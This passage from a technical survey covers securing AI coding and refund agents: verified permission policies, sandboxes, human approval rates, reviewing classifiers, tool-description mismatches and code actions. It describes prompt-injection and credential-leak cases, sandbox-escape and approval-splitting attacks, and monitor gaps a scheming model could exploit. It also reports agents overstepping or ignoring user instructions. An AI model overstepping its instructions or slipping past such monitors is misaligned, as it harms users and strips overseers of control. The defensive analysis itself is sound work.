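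              1: delete B, once      1: delete A or B, once
              2: delete A, once      2: delete A, once

A, then B     A uses 2, B uses 1     A uses 1, B is refused
B, then A     B uses 1, A uses 2     B uses 1, A uses 2
A, then A     A uses 2, A refused    A uses 1, A uses 2
```

The change makes a legitimate task fail and lets the agent delete A twice, although it appears only to add permissions. A test that deletes B and then A still passes. A comparison of single calls, like Progent's, would show no difference, because both versions permit each deletion on its own.

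Choosing the grant more cleverly wouldn't always help. Suppose one grant covers A or B and another covers A or C. The monitor has to count the deletion of A against one of them without knowing whether B or C will be requested next, so it may use up the grant that the next request needs. Shivakumar and colleagues credit this argument to Adam Barth and John Mitchell, who observed the same problem in digital-rights licences in 2006.

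Agenra therefore uses proofs to check policy changes. It looks for a relation between the old and new counters such that whenever the old policy allows a call, the new one does too, and the relation still holds afterwards. If it finds one, then by induction every sequence of calls that worked before still works. If a developer only raises a quota, for example, each grant always has at least as much left as it had under the old policy. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes, of which 21 kept every legitimate task working and 30 did not. The checks certified all 21 and none of the 30. Nearly half of the changes were reorderings of a single four-grant policy, so the set tests the method but doesn't show what changes developers usually make. The checks also certified a real change, in which the makers of the app builder Dyad raised a free-message quota from five to ten.

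A change to a permission policy can be unsafe even if every old task still works. For example, raising an agent's quota for sending a report from one to two breaks no old task, but it lets the agent send a second copy.

### What Agenra's proofs assume

Shivakumar and colleagues used Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to write the part of Agenra that decides whether to allow each call. They proved, among other things, that no grant exceeds its quota and that an approval for one exact call works only once. The proofs apply to the functions that run in the deployed monitor, not to a separate model of them. A short workflow takes about 1 to 3 milliseconds with the monitor, including the time spent running the tools.

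The proofs depend on many assumptions that they do not establish. The Python code that translates policies and passes calls to Lean must be correct, as must Lean's compiler and runtime. Every tool must do only what its declaration lists. The application must classify its data correctly, choose the right directory for looking up addresses and issue approvals properly. Tools must be reachable only through the monitor, and calls must come one at a time. The barrier between agent and monitor relies on Python objects, so it would not stop arbitrary Python code. Shivakumar and colleagues tested the assumption about declarations by registering a deletion tool that did more than it declared, and the monitor let an undeclared deletion through.

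With all this in place, the theorem has roughly this form:

```
for every call c and state s:
    if c runs in state s, then the policy permits c in state s
```

As with the refund cap, the guarantee holds whatever the model outputs. But it covers only the rules as written, and Agenra's example shows how easily those can fall short of what people meant. The task was to send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The original policy required the body to be public but didn't require it to come from the report, so it would have accepted any public text. Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the body must come from `Sanitize`. An agent could still run an attacker's text through `Sanitize` and send the result, unless another rule restricts what `Sanitize` may take as input.

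*Containment Verification* describes a related problem, where a proof succeeds because part of the safety property never applies to anything. If the shop forbids refunds on orders marked "fraud" but its database records them as "FRAUD", every refund obeys the rule, including refunds on fraudulent orders.

Some systems depend on a model for the facts as well. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to look for gaps in a set of policies before deployment, but at run time a model fills in certain facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. FAVA's guarantee likewise applies only after a model has turned text into a graph of permissions. On two benchmarks where it had to work from task descriptions, FAVA blocked nearly everything dangerous but allowed only 3 of 72 harmless tasks, partly because it refuses anything it classifies as ambiguous. With the same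 solver, it made no mistakes on recorded runs whose data already had labels.

Even correct rules about tool calls don't guarantee that a task ends safely. Dantas and colleagues highlight a study of agents that handle transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. Rules about tool calls also don't cover what an agent tells the user. In the NOMOS tests, four of the five successful travel attacks only made the agent recommend a particular hotel, which involves no tool call that a gate could block.

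### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that cover the consequences of a tool call as well as the call itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with a safety specification, a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as medicines without them are. In what he called a toy example, his group had extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network and proved it correct for all numbers.

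Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects mainly to the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong proof about the real world. A proponent replying below the essay agreed with most of the specific points but expected AI systems to become far more capable at mathematics. That has happened, and coding agents now write proofs that once took experts. This reduces the work of verification but doesn't supply the measurements that Dickson says are missing.

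Critics and proponents also disagree about what the guarantee would be. Dickson said most advocates believe a failure rate of 0% can be proved. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair, since a specification can include probabilities of harm.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by some of the approach's proponents, proposes it for systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would soundly model human psychology or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Another comment called the hope of verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible" but praised plans for monitoring AI systems as they run.

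The refund agent shows where the two sides disagree. Proving that it stays within its daily cap of 2,000 dollars requires no world model, because the harness controls the payments, and few critics would object to such a proof. Proving a bound on losses to false claims does require a world model. Suppose the shop's records show that 3% of the money customers claim is for goods that arrived intact. Even if the agent pays every claim, the shop can expect to lose at most 60 dollars a day. Martinez Suñe could fairly call that a quantitative guarantee. But the 3% comes from a time when staff questioned customers, and more people may lie once they learn that the agent pays everyone.

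## Sandboxes and human approval

Suppose the shop also uses a coding agent to maintain its website. This agent mostly sends shell commands, which a permission layer can't check field by field as it checks a refund. Developers mainly limit such agents with a sandbox, which restricts what the commands can reach, and an approval step, which lets a person or a second model stop a command before it runs.

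### How a sandbox works

A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system. An operating-system sandbox attaches restrictions to a program and to everything that program starts, and the kernel applies them to each request. The shop might choose these:

```
read:     anything except customer records and saved passwords
write:    only inside the website folder
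network:  none
```

If a command tries to change a file elsewhere, the kernel blocks the change, regardless of which program made the request or what the model wrote to start that program. Like the proof of the refund cap, this limit covers every possible output of the model. It depends on the kernel and the settings being correct, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox works only if all the relevant effects pass through it. A publishing tool that runs outside the sandbox, for example, would not be subject to these limits.

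On Linux, Codex runs each command in Bubblewrap, a program that gives the command a private view of the computer, with no network and most files read-only. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex also keeps some folders read-only inside the area where the agent may write. One of these folders holds Codex's settings, so a sandboxed command can't loosen the rules that apply to it.

A container gives a program its own file system and network but shares the host computer's kernel, so, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out, a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. gVisor reduces this risk by handling the program's requests in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, but this slows the program down. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel must still break out of the software that runs the machine. *SideKernel* (2026) considers a virtual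 machine stronger than a container, but says that whether it is stronger than an operating-system sandbox depends on which attacks one expects. Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but Firecracker, a minimal version, starts in a few hundred milliseconds, so a service can give every job its own machine.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different sandbox for each product. On its chat website, Claude runs code in a gVisor container. Claude Code uses an operating-system sandbox. Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine because its users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe. The virtual machine contains the folder the user selected but not the user's stored passwords. However, the security software that companies install on laptops can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

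### Commands and their effects

A harness can also try to recognise dangerous commands from their text. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and in 52 of them such a filter had failed. Different commands can have the same effect, so a rule against the standard delete command doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the same file. One command can also have different effects:

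```
Monday:   python3 tidy.py    deletes temporary files
Tuesday:  python3 tidy.py    deletes the product photos
```

The agent edited `tidy.py` between Monday's run and Tuesday's. A filter that checks only the command must allow or block it on both days, so it is wrong on one of them. Adding patterns won't help, because the command is identical. The filter could also check the script, but the script may call other programs, and no general procedure can determine from a program's code everything it will do. If the sandbox makes the photo folder read-only, Monday's clean-up still succeeds and Tuesday's deletion fails.

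Developers have put a lot of work into command filters. Zhong and colleagues counted about 4,700 lines of code in Codex's filter. The coding agent OpenCode parses the grammar of each command, so a user who chooses "always allow" for one git command doesn't permit every git command. These filters probably prevent many accidents, but an auditor who has read every line of their code still can't say which files are safe.

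In 41 of the reports, the sandbox was a bad fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate builds and tests, and the harness then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox, which encouraged users to turn it off. Others were too permissive. Among the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files outside the project, so most of the harm was inside it, where a typical sandbox lets the agent write.

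Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that treats an agent's changes much like a database transaction. It holds the changes back until the user accepts or discards them, and shows the agent what each command did. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and asked the user fewer questions.

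Network limits can also permit more than intended. Cowork's sandbox had to allow traffic to Anthropic's service. An outside researcher showed that planted instructions could make Claude send a user's files to someone else's account on that service. The sandbox had worked as designed, since the address was on the permitted list. Anthropic now checks whose account each request uses, and recommends treating a permitted address as permission to use everything available there.

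### How Codex and Claude Code divide the work

Codex and Claude Code combine the same main elements but rely on them differently. The comparison below draws on the July 2026 source study by Barbaste and colleagues and on work by Zhong and colleagues.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Match the beginning of a command; can include test examples | Match tools, paths and command patterns |
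| Reviewing model | Judges requests that would otherwise go to the user | Judges actions that the rules leave open |
| Prompt to the user | Mainly for actions outside the sandbox | For actions that rules and model leave unsettled |
| Operating-system sandbox | On by default, with an option to rerun a command outside it | Optional |

Codex runs most commands inside the sandbox without asking for approval, and the other checks matter mainly when a command needs to go outside it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewing model doesn't examine routine actions that the sandbox already permits. In Claude Code, what a command can reach depends on rules and judgements unless the user has turned on the sandbox.

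An auditor can therefore say more about Codex with its default settings, but only about commands that stay in the sandbox. If the reviewing model approves a request to leave it, the command runs without the sandbox's limits. An organisation can restrict Codex further with settings that individual users can't override. OpenAI (2026) describes using such settings to make the sandbox mandatory for its own staff, permit a list of network addresses and block others.

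Six of the eleven harnesses in the source study have no built-in operating-system sandbox for commands run on the user's own machine. One of them, Hermes, blocks a short list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping a disk, even when the user has turned off every other check.

### What people approve

Claude Code originally asked its users before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

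The form of the prompt may explain part of this difference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts show a raw command on one line, which gives the user little to judge by. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, but the prompt for `python3 tidy.py` would look the same on Monday and Tuesday, whatever the script did each day.

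Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While each tester worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits older research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. People may be more careful with their own files than in a test environment, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work.

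Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules permit any Python program, which is nearly the same as permitting everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect growing trust less than habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working.

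Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. This may be a sensible way to supervise work that version control can restore, though it is less useful for a command that does immediate damage.

Even an attentive person can judge only the actions that the harness submits for approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an attacker who splits a large payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The attack always worked when the policy had no limit on the total and never worked when the policy had one. The shop's daily refund limit would similarly stop losses that no single approval prompt would reveal.

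### Replacing prompts with sandboxes and models

After Anthropic introduced its sandbox for Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. The sandbox protects the rest of the computer, so fewer actions inside it need human approval.

OpenAI has a reviewing model handle most of the actions that would otherwise need human approval because they fall outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found another way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other 3, whereas without the reviewer it would have stopped 720 times.

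In tests with invented cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent went dangerously beyond its instructions, and 99.3% of those caused by several kinds of prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer gives no deterministic guarantee, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

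In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. Edits inside the project are also allowed, because the user can review them later. A classifier, another Claude model, judges most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't use explanations to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly.

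In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had authorised. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history.

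In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier did much better than the testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Adding a human check would have helped little, because the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Butler and Finelli's warning against assuming that separately written programs fail independently seems to apply here too.

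Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says auto mode may be worse than manual approval for someone who checks every action carefully.

Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the Claude result is mostly evidence about the models rather than the classifier, as one would expect on the model-first view. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review prevented many attacks, lowering the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

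Neither kind of check helps much when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step that sent credentials to an outsider. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would reliably have stopped it, because the request appeared to be what the user wanted.

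### Several routes to the same power

A coding agent can often do the same thing in several ways. If the file tool in the shop's harness blocks access to the password file, the agent may still be able to read it with a shell command. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of gap in 77 of their 290 reports.

Dai and colleagues found that 152 of the 157 open-source agent projects they surveyed gave agents several overlapping ways to perform similar actions. Gemini CLI, for example, can act through a shell, file tools, a browser and external tool servers. Among the 152 projects, 142 (93.4%) had some form of approval or authorisation, and 106 (69.7%) had sandboxing or other isolation. Dai and colleagues counted a control if it was visible anywhere in a project, so these figures don't show that the controls work or cover every route. They also found that developers often applied controls unevenly.

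Whether an action is checked can also depend on how a person starts the agent. In 123 projects, an action that the harness checks during interactive use may also be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic one. Unattended runs need particular care because nobody is there to answer a prompt. OpenCode rejects every approval request in such runs, which is inconvenient but safe.

Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the resource it protects. The shop would write one rule for the password file, apply it to every tool and mode, and add a test that fails if anyone removes the protection from any of them. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. An operating-system sandbox comes close to it for local files, because every program inside the sandbox has to go through the same kernel.

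### Programs outside the boundary

*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that security research in 2026 found several coding agents whose approval check examined something different from what finally ran. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a related mismatch, in which a trusted program outside the sandbox reads what the agent wrote inside it.

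A file that an agent writes can cause harm outside the sandbox even if the agent never leaves it, because editors, build tools and version-control programs read project files and treat some of them as instructions. These programs usually run with the user's full authority. An auditor has to find every such program and either count it as part of the trusted computing base or make sure it handles the agent's files as untrusted input.

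Anthropic fixed a similar ordering mistake in Claude Code, which read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In each case Anthropic describes, the fix was to wait for the user's answer. Keeping settings files read-only, as Codex does with its own, reduces the risk from files that the agent writes.

The shop's developer may still build the website from files the agent has just changed, on a laptop that holds the payment password. The agent's sandbox doesn't cover that build. Running the build in a second sandbox, without the password or a network connection, would again limit what the agent's changes can do.

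## Prompts and tool descriptions as part of the program

What the shop's coding agent does in its sandbox depends partly on text people write for the model, including the prompt, project instruction files and tool descriptions. Developers usually store this text with the code, and editing it can change an agent's behaviour as much as editing a function, but compilers and type checkers do not check it.

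A tool definition contains both kinds of material: a name and schema for the harness, and a description that the model uses to decide when to call the tool. The shop might describe its refund tool in either of these ways:

```
name:        issue_refund
arguments:   order_id, amount, payee

version A:   "Refund an order."
version B:   "Refund an eligible order after checking evidence."
```

A model that reads a complaint about a broken teapot might call the tool immediately with version A, but first ask the customer for a photograph with version B. The executable code is the same in both versions, so the agent can make the same payments and every scripted test gives the same result.

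Version B could also make the agent less careful. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool description is both a specification of what the tool does and a prompt that guides the model. The programmer meant Version B as an instruction to the model, but a model could read it as a specification and conclude that `issue_refund` checks the evidence itself. The model might then pass every claim to the tool and expect it to reject the bad ones, when the tool checks no evidence.

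### What a reviewer can check

Version control shows a reviewer what changed in a prompt or tool description, and when. The reviewer can check whether the new wording is true of the code, whether it conflicts with other instructions and whether it mentions tools that don't exist. Predicting its effect is much harder, because that depends on the model and on everything else in the context, whereas a programming language defines what each statement does.

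Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a tool's description drastically increased how often models chose it over competing tools.

Some of the prompt text may not be in the repository. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI now delivers Codex's prompts for each model from its servers, so it can change them without releasing a new version of the program. An auditor who has only the installed source code would miss such a change.

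### Descriptions that do not match the code

Tools often come from outside too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to servers, which are programs that offer tools. When an agent connects, the server sends the tools' names, schemas and descriptions, and the harness puts these in the model's context. The model never receives the tools' code. If the shop used a payment company's MCP server, that company would write part of the shop's prompt.

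A company that provides a tool could change the tool's description later. Gertler and colleagues describe the "rug-pull" attack, in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted. A harness could save a copy of each tool definition and require a new review if the definition changes, though this would not reveal a change to the code on the company's server.

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. They counted a mismatch if a tool's function differed from its description or the tool had side effects that the description left out. About 10% of the tools had a mismatch, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 11% of the tools had no description. The most common mismatch was a description that overstated what the tool could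 do.

One tool for placing orders on a financial exchange is described as asking the user for explicit approval first, but its code submits the order immediately. A model relying on that description might reasonably call the tool with an order that still needs a person to check it for mistakes. Another tool is supposed to convert PDF files on the user's own computer, but it uploads them to an outside service.

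Established products have similar problems. Barbaste and colleagues found one in OpenCode. According to the description of its editing tool, the model will get an error if it tries to edit a file it hasn't read, but the tool has no code to track which files the model has read.

Descriptions can also be accurate but unhelpful. Hasan and colleagues had three language models score the descriptions of 856 tools against a rubric, and 97.1% had at least one defect. The purpose was unclear in 56%, and about 90% didn't state the tool's limitations. The full description of PayPal's official invoice tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." The 97.1% figure is partly due to a strict rubric, which also requires good examples. But the study found that removing the examples from improved descriptions made no significant difference to agents' success.

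### What better descriptions achieve

Hasan and colleagues then had a model rewrite the tool descriptions in a benchmark of 231 tasks and tested four models from 2025. The median gain in success rate was 5.85 percentage points. GPT-4.1 improved from 18% to 29%, while GLM-4.5 stayed at about 25%. Three of the models took between 54% and 102% more steps than before, which makes an agent slower and more expensive. The success rate fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area.

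For three of the models, the scores with the old descriptions came from an earlier publication, so other differences between the experiments may have affected the comparison. The researchers ran the fourth model with both sets of descriptions, and its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2%.

Longer tool descriptions did not always help. On financial tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 57.5% of the time with the full new descriptions and 67.5% with only the purpose and usage guidelines. The difference is four tasks out of 40 and could be chance, but the full description of a share-price tool included a vague warning about a contradiction in the tool's behaviour, which may have confused the model.

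A description can also discourage a model from making dangerous calls. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents SpellSmith, which adds security guidance to tool descriptions without changing server code. For each risky tool, SpellSmith lists the sensitive operation, the arguments an attacker might control and the requests the model should refuse. It can also prompt the model to reconsider a call before the harness runs it.

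The researchers tested this on GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts aimed at real flaws in MCP servers. One such flaw let a tool for converting web pages fetch private pages from the server's own network. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded:

| Security text in the description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
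| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as one about the flaw SpellSmith had identified, and better than a general warning. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model more cautious, and the warning's accuracy matters less than one would expect of a specification. Asking the model to reconsider helped more on its own than any of the descriptions did. The experiment used only malicious prompts, so it doesn't show how many legitimate requests a more cautious model would refuse.

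The vulnerable code also remains, and another model might be easier to manipulate. But in the same study, code fixes took 37 days on average, and 4 of 41 left the flaw exploitable. Better descriptions could reduce the risk while users wait for a fix.

### How developers change prompts

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 repositories, up to August 2024. Developers mentioned only 21.9% of the changes in their commit messages, some as briefly as "Tweak prompts". Some changes made a prompt internally inconsistent, and some did not affect the model as the developer intended. These findings predate most of today's coding agents, but *Prompt-with-Me* (2025) also reports that developers rarely version, review or maintain prompts as they do source code.

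Coding agents have brought another kind of prompt into repositories. Many of these agents automatically read a file called AGENTS.md, where developers write instructions for working on the project. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes common defects in these files and ways to detect them. Counting lines is enough to find files that are too long, with 200 as the threshold, but finding conflicting instructions requires a language model.

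Dai, Openja and colleagues found that only about half of the open-source projects they surveyed had evaluations or similar tests that might detect the effect of an edited instruction. Even in those projects, developers may not rerun the tests after changing one sentence.

### Rules that agents ignore and rules that disappear

Of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, 56 involved an agent that didn't follow the user's instructions. In 38 of these, the model ignored an instruction. One agent's explanation was that it focuses on the problem and tends to "skip the step of checking the rules", but a model's account of its own reasons isn't reliable evidence. In 28, including some of the same 38, the instruction had dropped out of the context when the harness shortened a long conversation. A better model can't follow a rule it no longer receives, but the harness could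 add the rule again each time it shortens the conversation. Because these reports are public complaints, they don't show how often agents break written rules.

Barbaste and colleagues say that the rules removed from harness prompts between April and July 2026 moved from prose to configuration, where the harness can enforce them. That would help an auditor, but one of their main examples looks more like a rule being deleted than moved.

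In April, nearly all the prompts that mentioned git, the version-control program, told the model not to commit changes unless the user asked. By July, Claude Code, OpenCode and Hermes still had this rule. Mistral Vibe's developers had deleted theirs and added instructions on how to commit. Codex's newest prompts didn't mention commits. Codex briefly had a setting for how to credit commits, but it was no longer in use by July. Barbaste and colleagues think developers removed such rules because they trusted newer models more. When a rule disappears from a prompt, an auditor therefore needs to find any code or setting that replaced it.

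Mistral Vibe's new prompt also separates critical instructions from defaults that the user may override. This may help the model resolve conflicts, but the labels are part of the prompt, so they don't enforce the distinction.

### Testing a sentence

Some mistakes in prompts are easy to test for. The mini-SWE-agent prompt, for example, names the command that the model must use to submit its work. *CASPER* (2026), which proposes a way to choose the most useful tests to rerun after a prompt or model change, includes an experiment that renamed this command. If a developer renamed it in the prompt but not in the harness, the agent might never submit anything. An ordinary test can check that the two names match.

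Testing whether a sentence changes behaviour takes live runs. The shop could delete "Refund damaged goods only", run the agent with and without it, and compare how often customers with intact goods get a refund. This resembles mutation testing, since a sentence is effectively untested if deleting it makes no test fail. If wrongful refunds rose from 5% to 20%, the shop would need about 70 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they rose from 5% to 8%, it would need over 1,000 with each. Testing every sentence of a 40-sentence prompt this way would take nearly 3,000 conversations, even if every effect were as large as the first.

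A check that compares descriptions with code uses fewer resources because it doesn't run the agent. Conventional analysers are little help, since the code may be sound but not do what its description says. Semgrep flagged only 5 of 197 tools with confirmed mismatches.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues built DCIChecker to check whether a tool's description matches its code. It collects the code, including the project's own functions that the tool calls, and asks a language model whether the description and code agree. It then asks separately whether they disagree. If the two answers conflict, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to have the model weigh the reasons for each. The wording of the question strongly affected the results. On 400 tools checked by hand, the first question alone found 47% of the mismatches. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms. The full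 procedure found 97% with few false alarms.

This figure is probably too high for ordinary use. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools, but it flagged only about one in nine in the full collection. It missed a mismatch in 5 of the 200 tools it passed. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches in the full collection and found about 83% of the total.

DCIChecker might flag version B of the refund description, because the code checks no evidence. The shop could then separate the instruction from the description of the tool:

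```
version C:   "Refund an order. This tool does not check evidence.
              Ask the customer for evidence before you call it."
```

Version C is true and much harder to misread, but the model may still skip the last sentence.

### Which rules can move into code

If breaking a rule would be costly, it is safer to enforce it in code, perhaps with a tool like NOMOS that compiles written policies into checks. To enforce a rule, the harness needs a definite condition and facts that don't depend on the model's word. These examples come from the refund agent and from coding agents:

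| Rule in a prompt | What code would need to enforce it |
|---|---|
| Refund at most 100 dollars | The amount in the tool call |
| Get the customer's approval before paying | A confirmation that the customer gives directly, for example with a button |
| Run the tests before committing | A record that this version of the code passed |
| Refund damaged goods only | A finding about the damage from someone the shop trusts |
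| Don't mislead the customer | A judgement of what the message means and whether it is true |
| Don't change more than the user asked for | A judgement of what the user wanted |

The rules about misleading customers and unrequested changes depend on judgements that no database can supply. A harness could limit how many files an agent changes, but that limit would allow an unwanted one-line edit and could block a fifty-file change that the user requested. A second model could judge each case, but it would need its own prompt, with the same problems. Developers mostly leave such rules as prose. Barbaste and colleagues found that six harnesses had very similarly worded instructions against doing more than the user asked. Instructions in skills, the stored packages that agents load when needed, have the same limits.

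Even when a rule can move into code, it is often worth keeping a sentence about it in the prompt. If the shop enforces its 30-day limit only in `allowed`, the agent may promise a refund that the harness then blocks. But the shop then has two copies of the rule. If it extends the limit to 60 days in the code and forgets the prompt, the agent will turn away customers who qualify, and no test of `allowed` will fail. The shop can avoid this by using the same number in both places:

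```
REFUND_DAYS = 30

PROMPT = "Refund only orders delivered in the last "
         + REFUND_DAYS + " days."

# in allowed:
days_since(order.delivered) <= REFUND_DAYS
```

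## Agents that act by writing programs

If a manager asks the refund agent to repay forty customers for a bad batch of teapots, the agent's loop has to make forty tool calls, and the model reads each result before writing the next call. Alternatively, the model could write a short program that loops over the customers, and the harness could run it once. A program that a model writes to act is called a code action.

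### From tool calls to programs

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the general case for this design, which they named CodeAct. They had 17 models act in three formats: Python programs, JSON tool calls, and plain-text tool calls. On 82 tasks that needed several tools, the best model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% with Python and 53.7% with the next best format, and needed about two fewer turns per task with Python. Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. Its advantage was smaller on tasks that needed only one call, so much of the gain probably came from loops, conditions and variables.

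Those models are obsolete, and the current case for code actions is largely that they use fewer tokens. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from one application to another. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript enters the model's context and the model writes it out again, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A program can instead pass the transcript in a variable. It can also filter a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and show the model only five. In another example, letting the model open tool definitions only when it needed them cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

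Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, add that models have seen a lot of real code in training but few tool calls. Their employer, Cloudflare, converts the tools on MCP servers into TypeScript functions and gives the model a single tool that runs TypeScript. Carey's *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post, describes applying the idea to the company's own services. Two tools, `search` and `execute`, cover more than 2,500 operations in about 1,000 tokens, whereas defining each operation separately would take 1.17 million. Code mode is on by default in Cloudflare's gateways to tool servers, according to *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

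Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex can also run tool calls as code, in the JavaScript engine V8. Programs in JAZ can start sub-agents, for example one for each of ten kinds of chart, and read the agent's whole history as a variable. Li and colleagues found that JAZ scored 73% on StuLife's memory-heavy tasks, while a version that had sub-agents but couldn't read the history this way scored 39%.

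Code actions make a list of tools less informative to an auditor. An auditor can learn from Cloudflare's two tool definitions that the agent can run JavaScript against the company's services, but must check the permissions the user granted to see which of the 2,500 operations it may perform.

### One loop through the refund agent

Suppose the shop adds a search tool, and a manager asks the agent to refund every blue teapot sold in March because they all arrived cracked. The model writes this:

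```
orders = find_orders(item="blue teapot", month="March")
for order in orders:
    issue_refund(order.id, order.price, order.payment_method)
```

A check before execution can show that the program calls only `find_orders` and `issue_refund`, so it sends no email. It can also show that each refund goes to the order's own payment method, and that nothing in the program limits the size or number of refunds. A detector like the one Hou and colleagues built for harness loops would not help here because developers run it before deployment, when this loop does not exist yet.

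The check can't determine how many orders will match, because that depends on the database. There may be 40. If the model misspells "March" and `find_orders` ignores months it doesn't recognise, the loop could refund every blue teapot the shop has ever sold.

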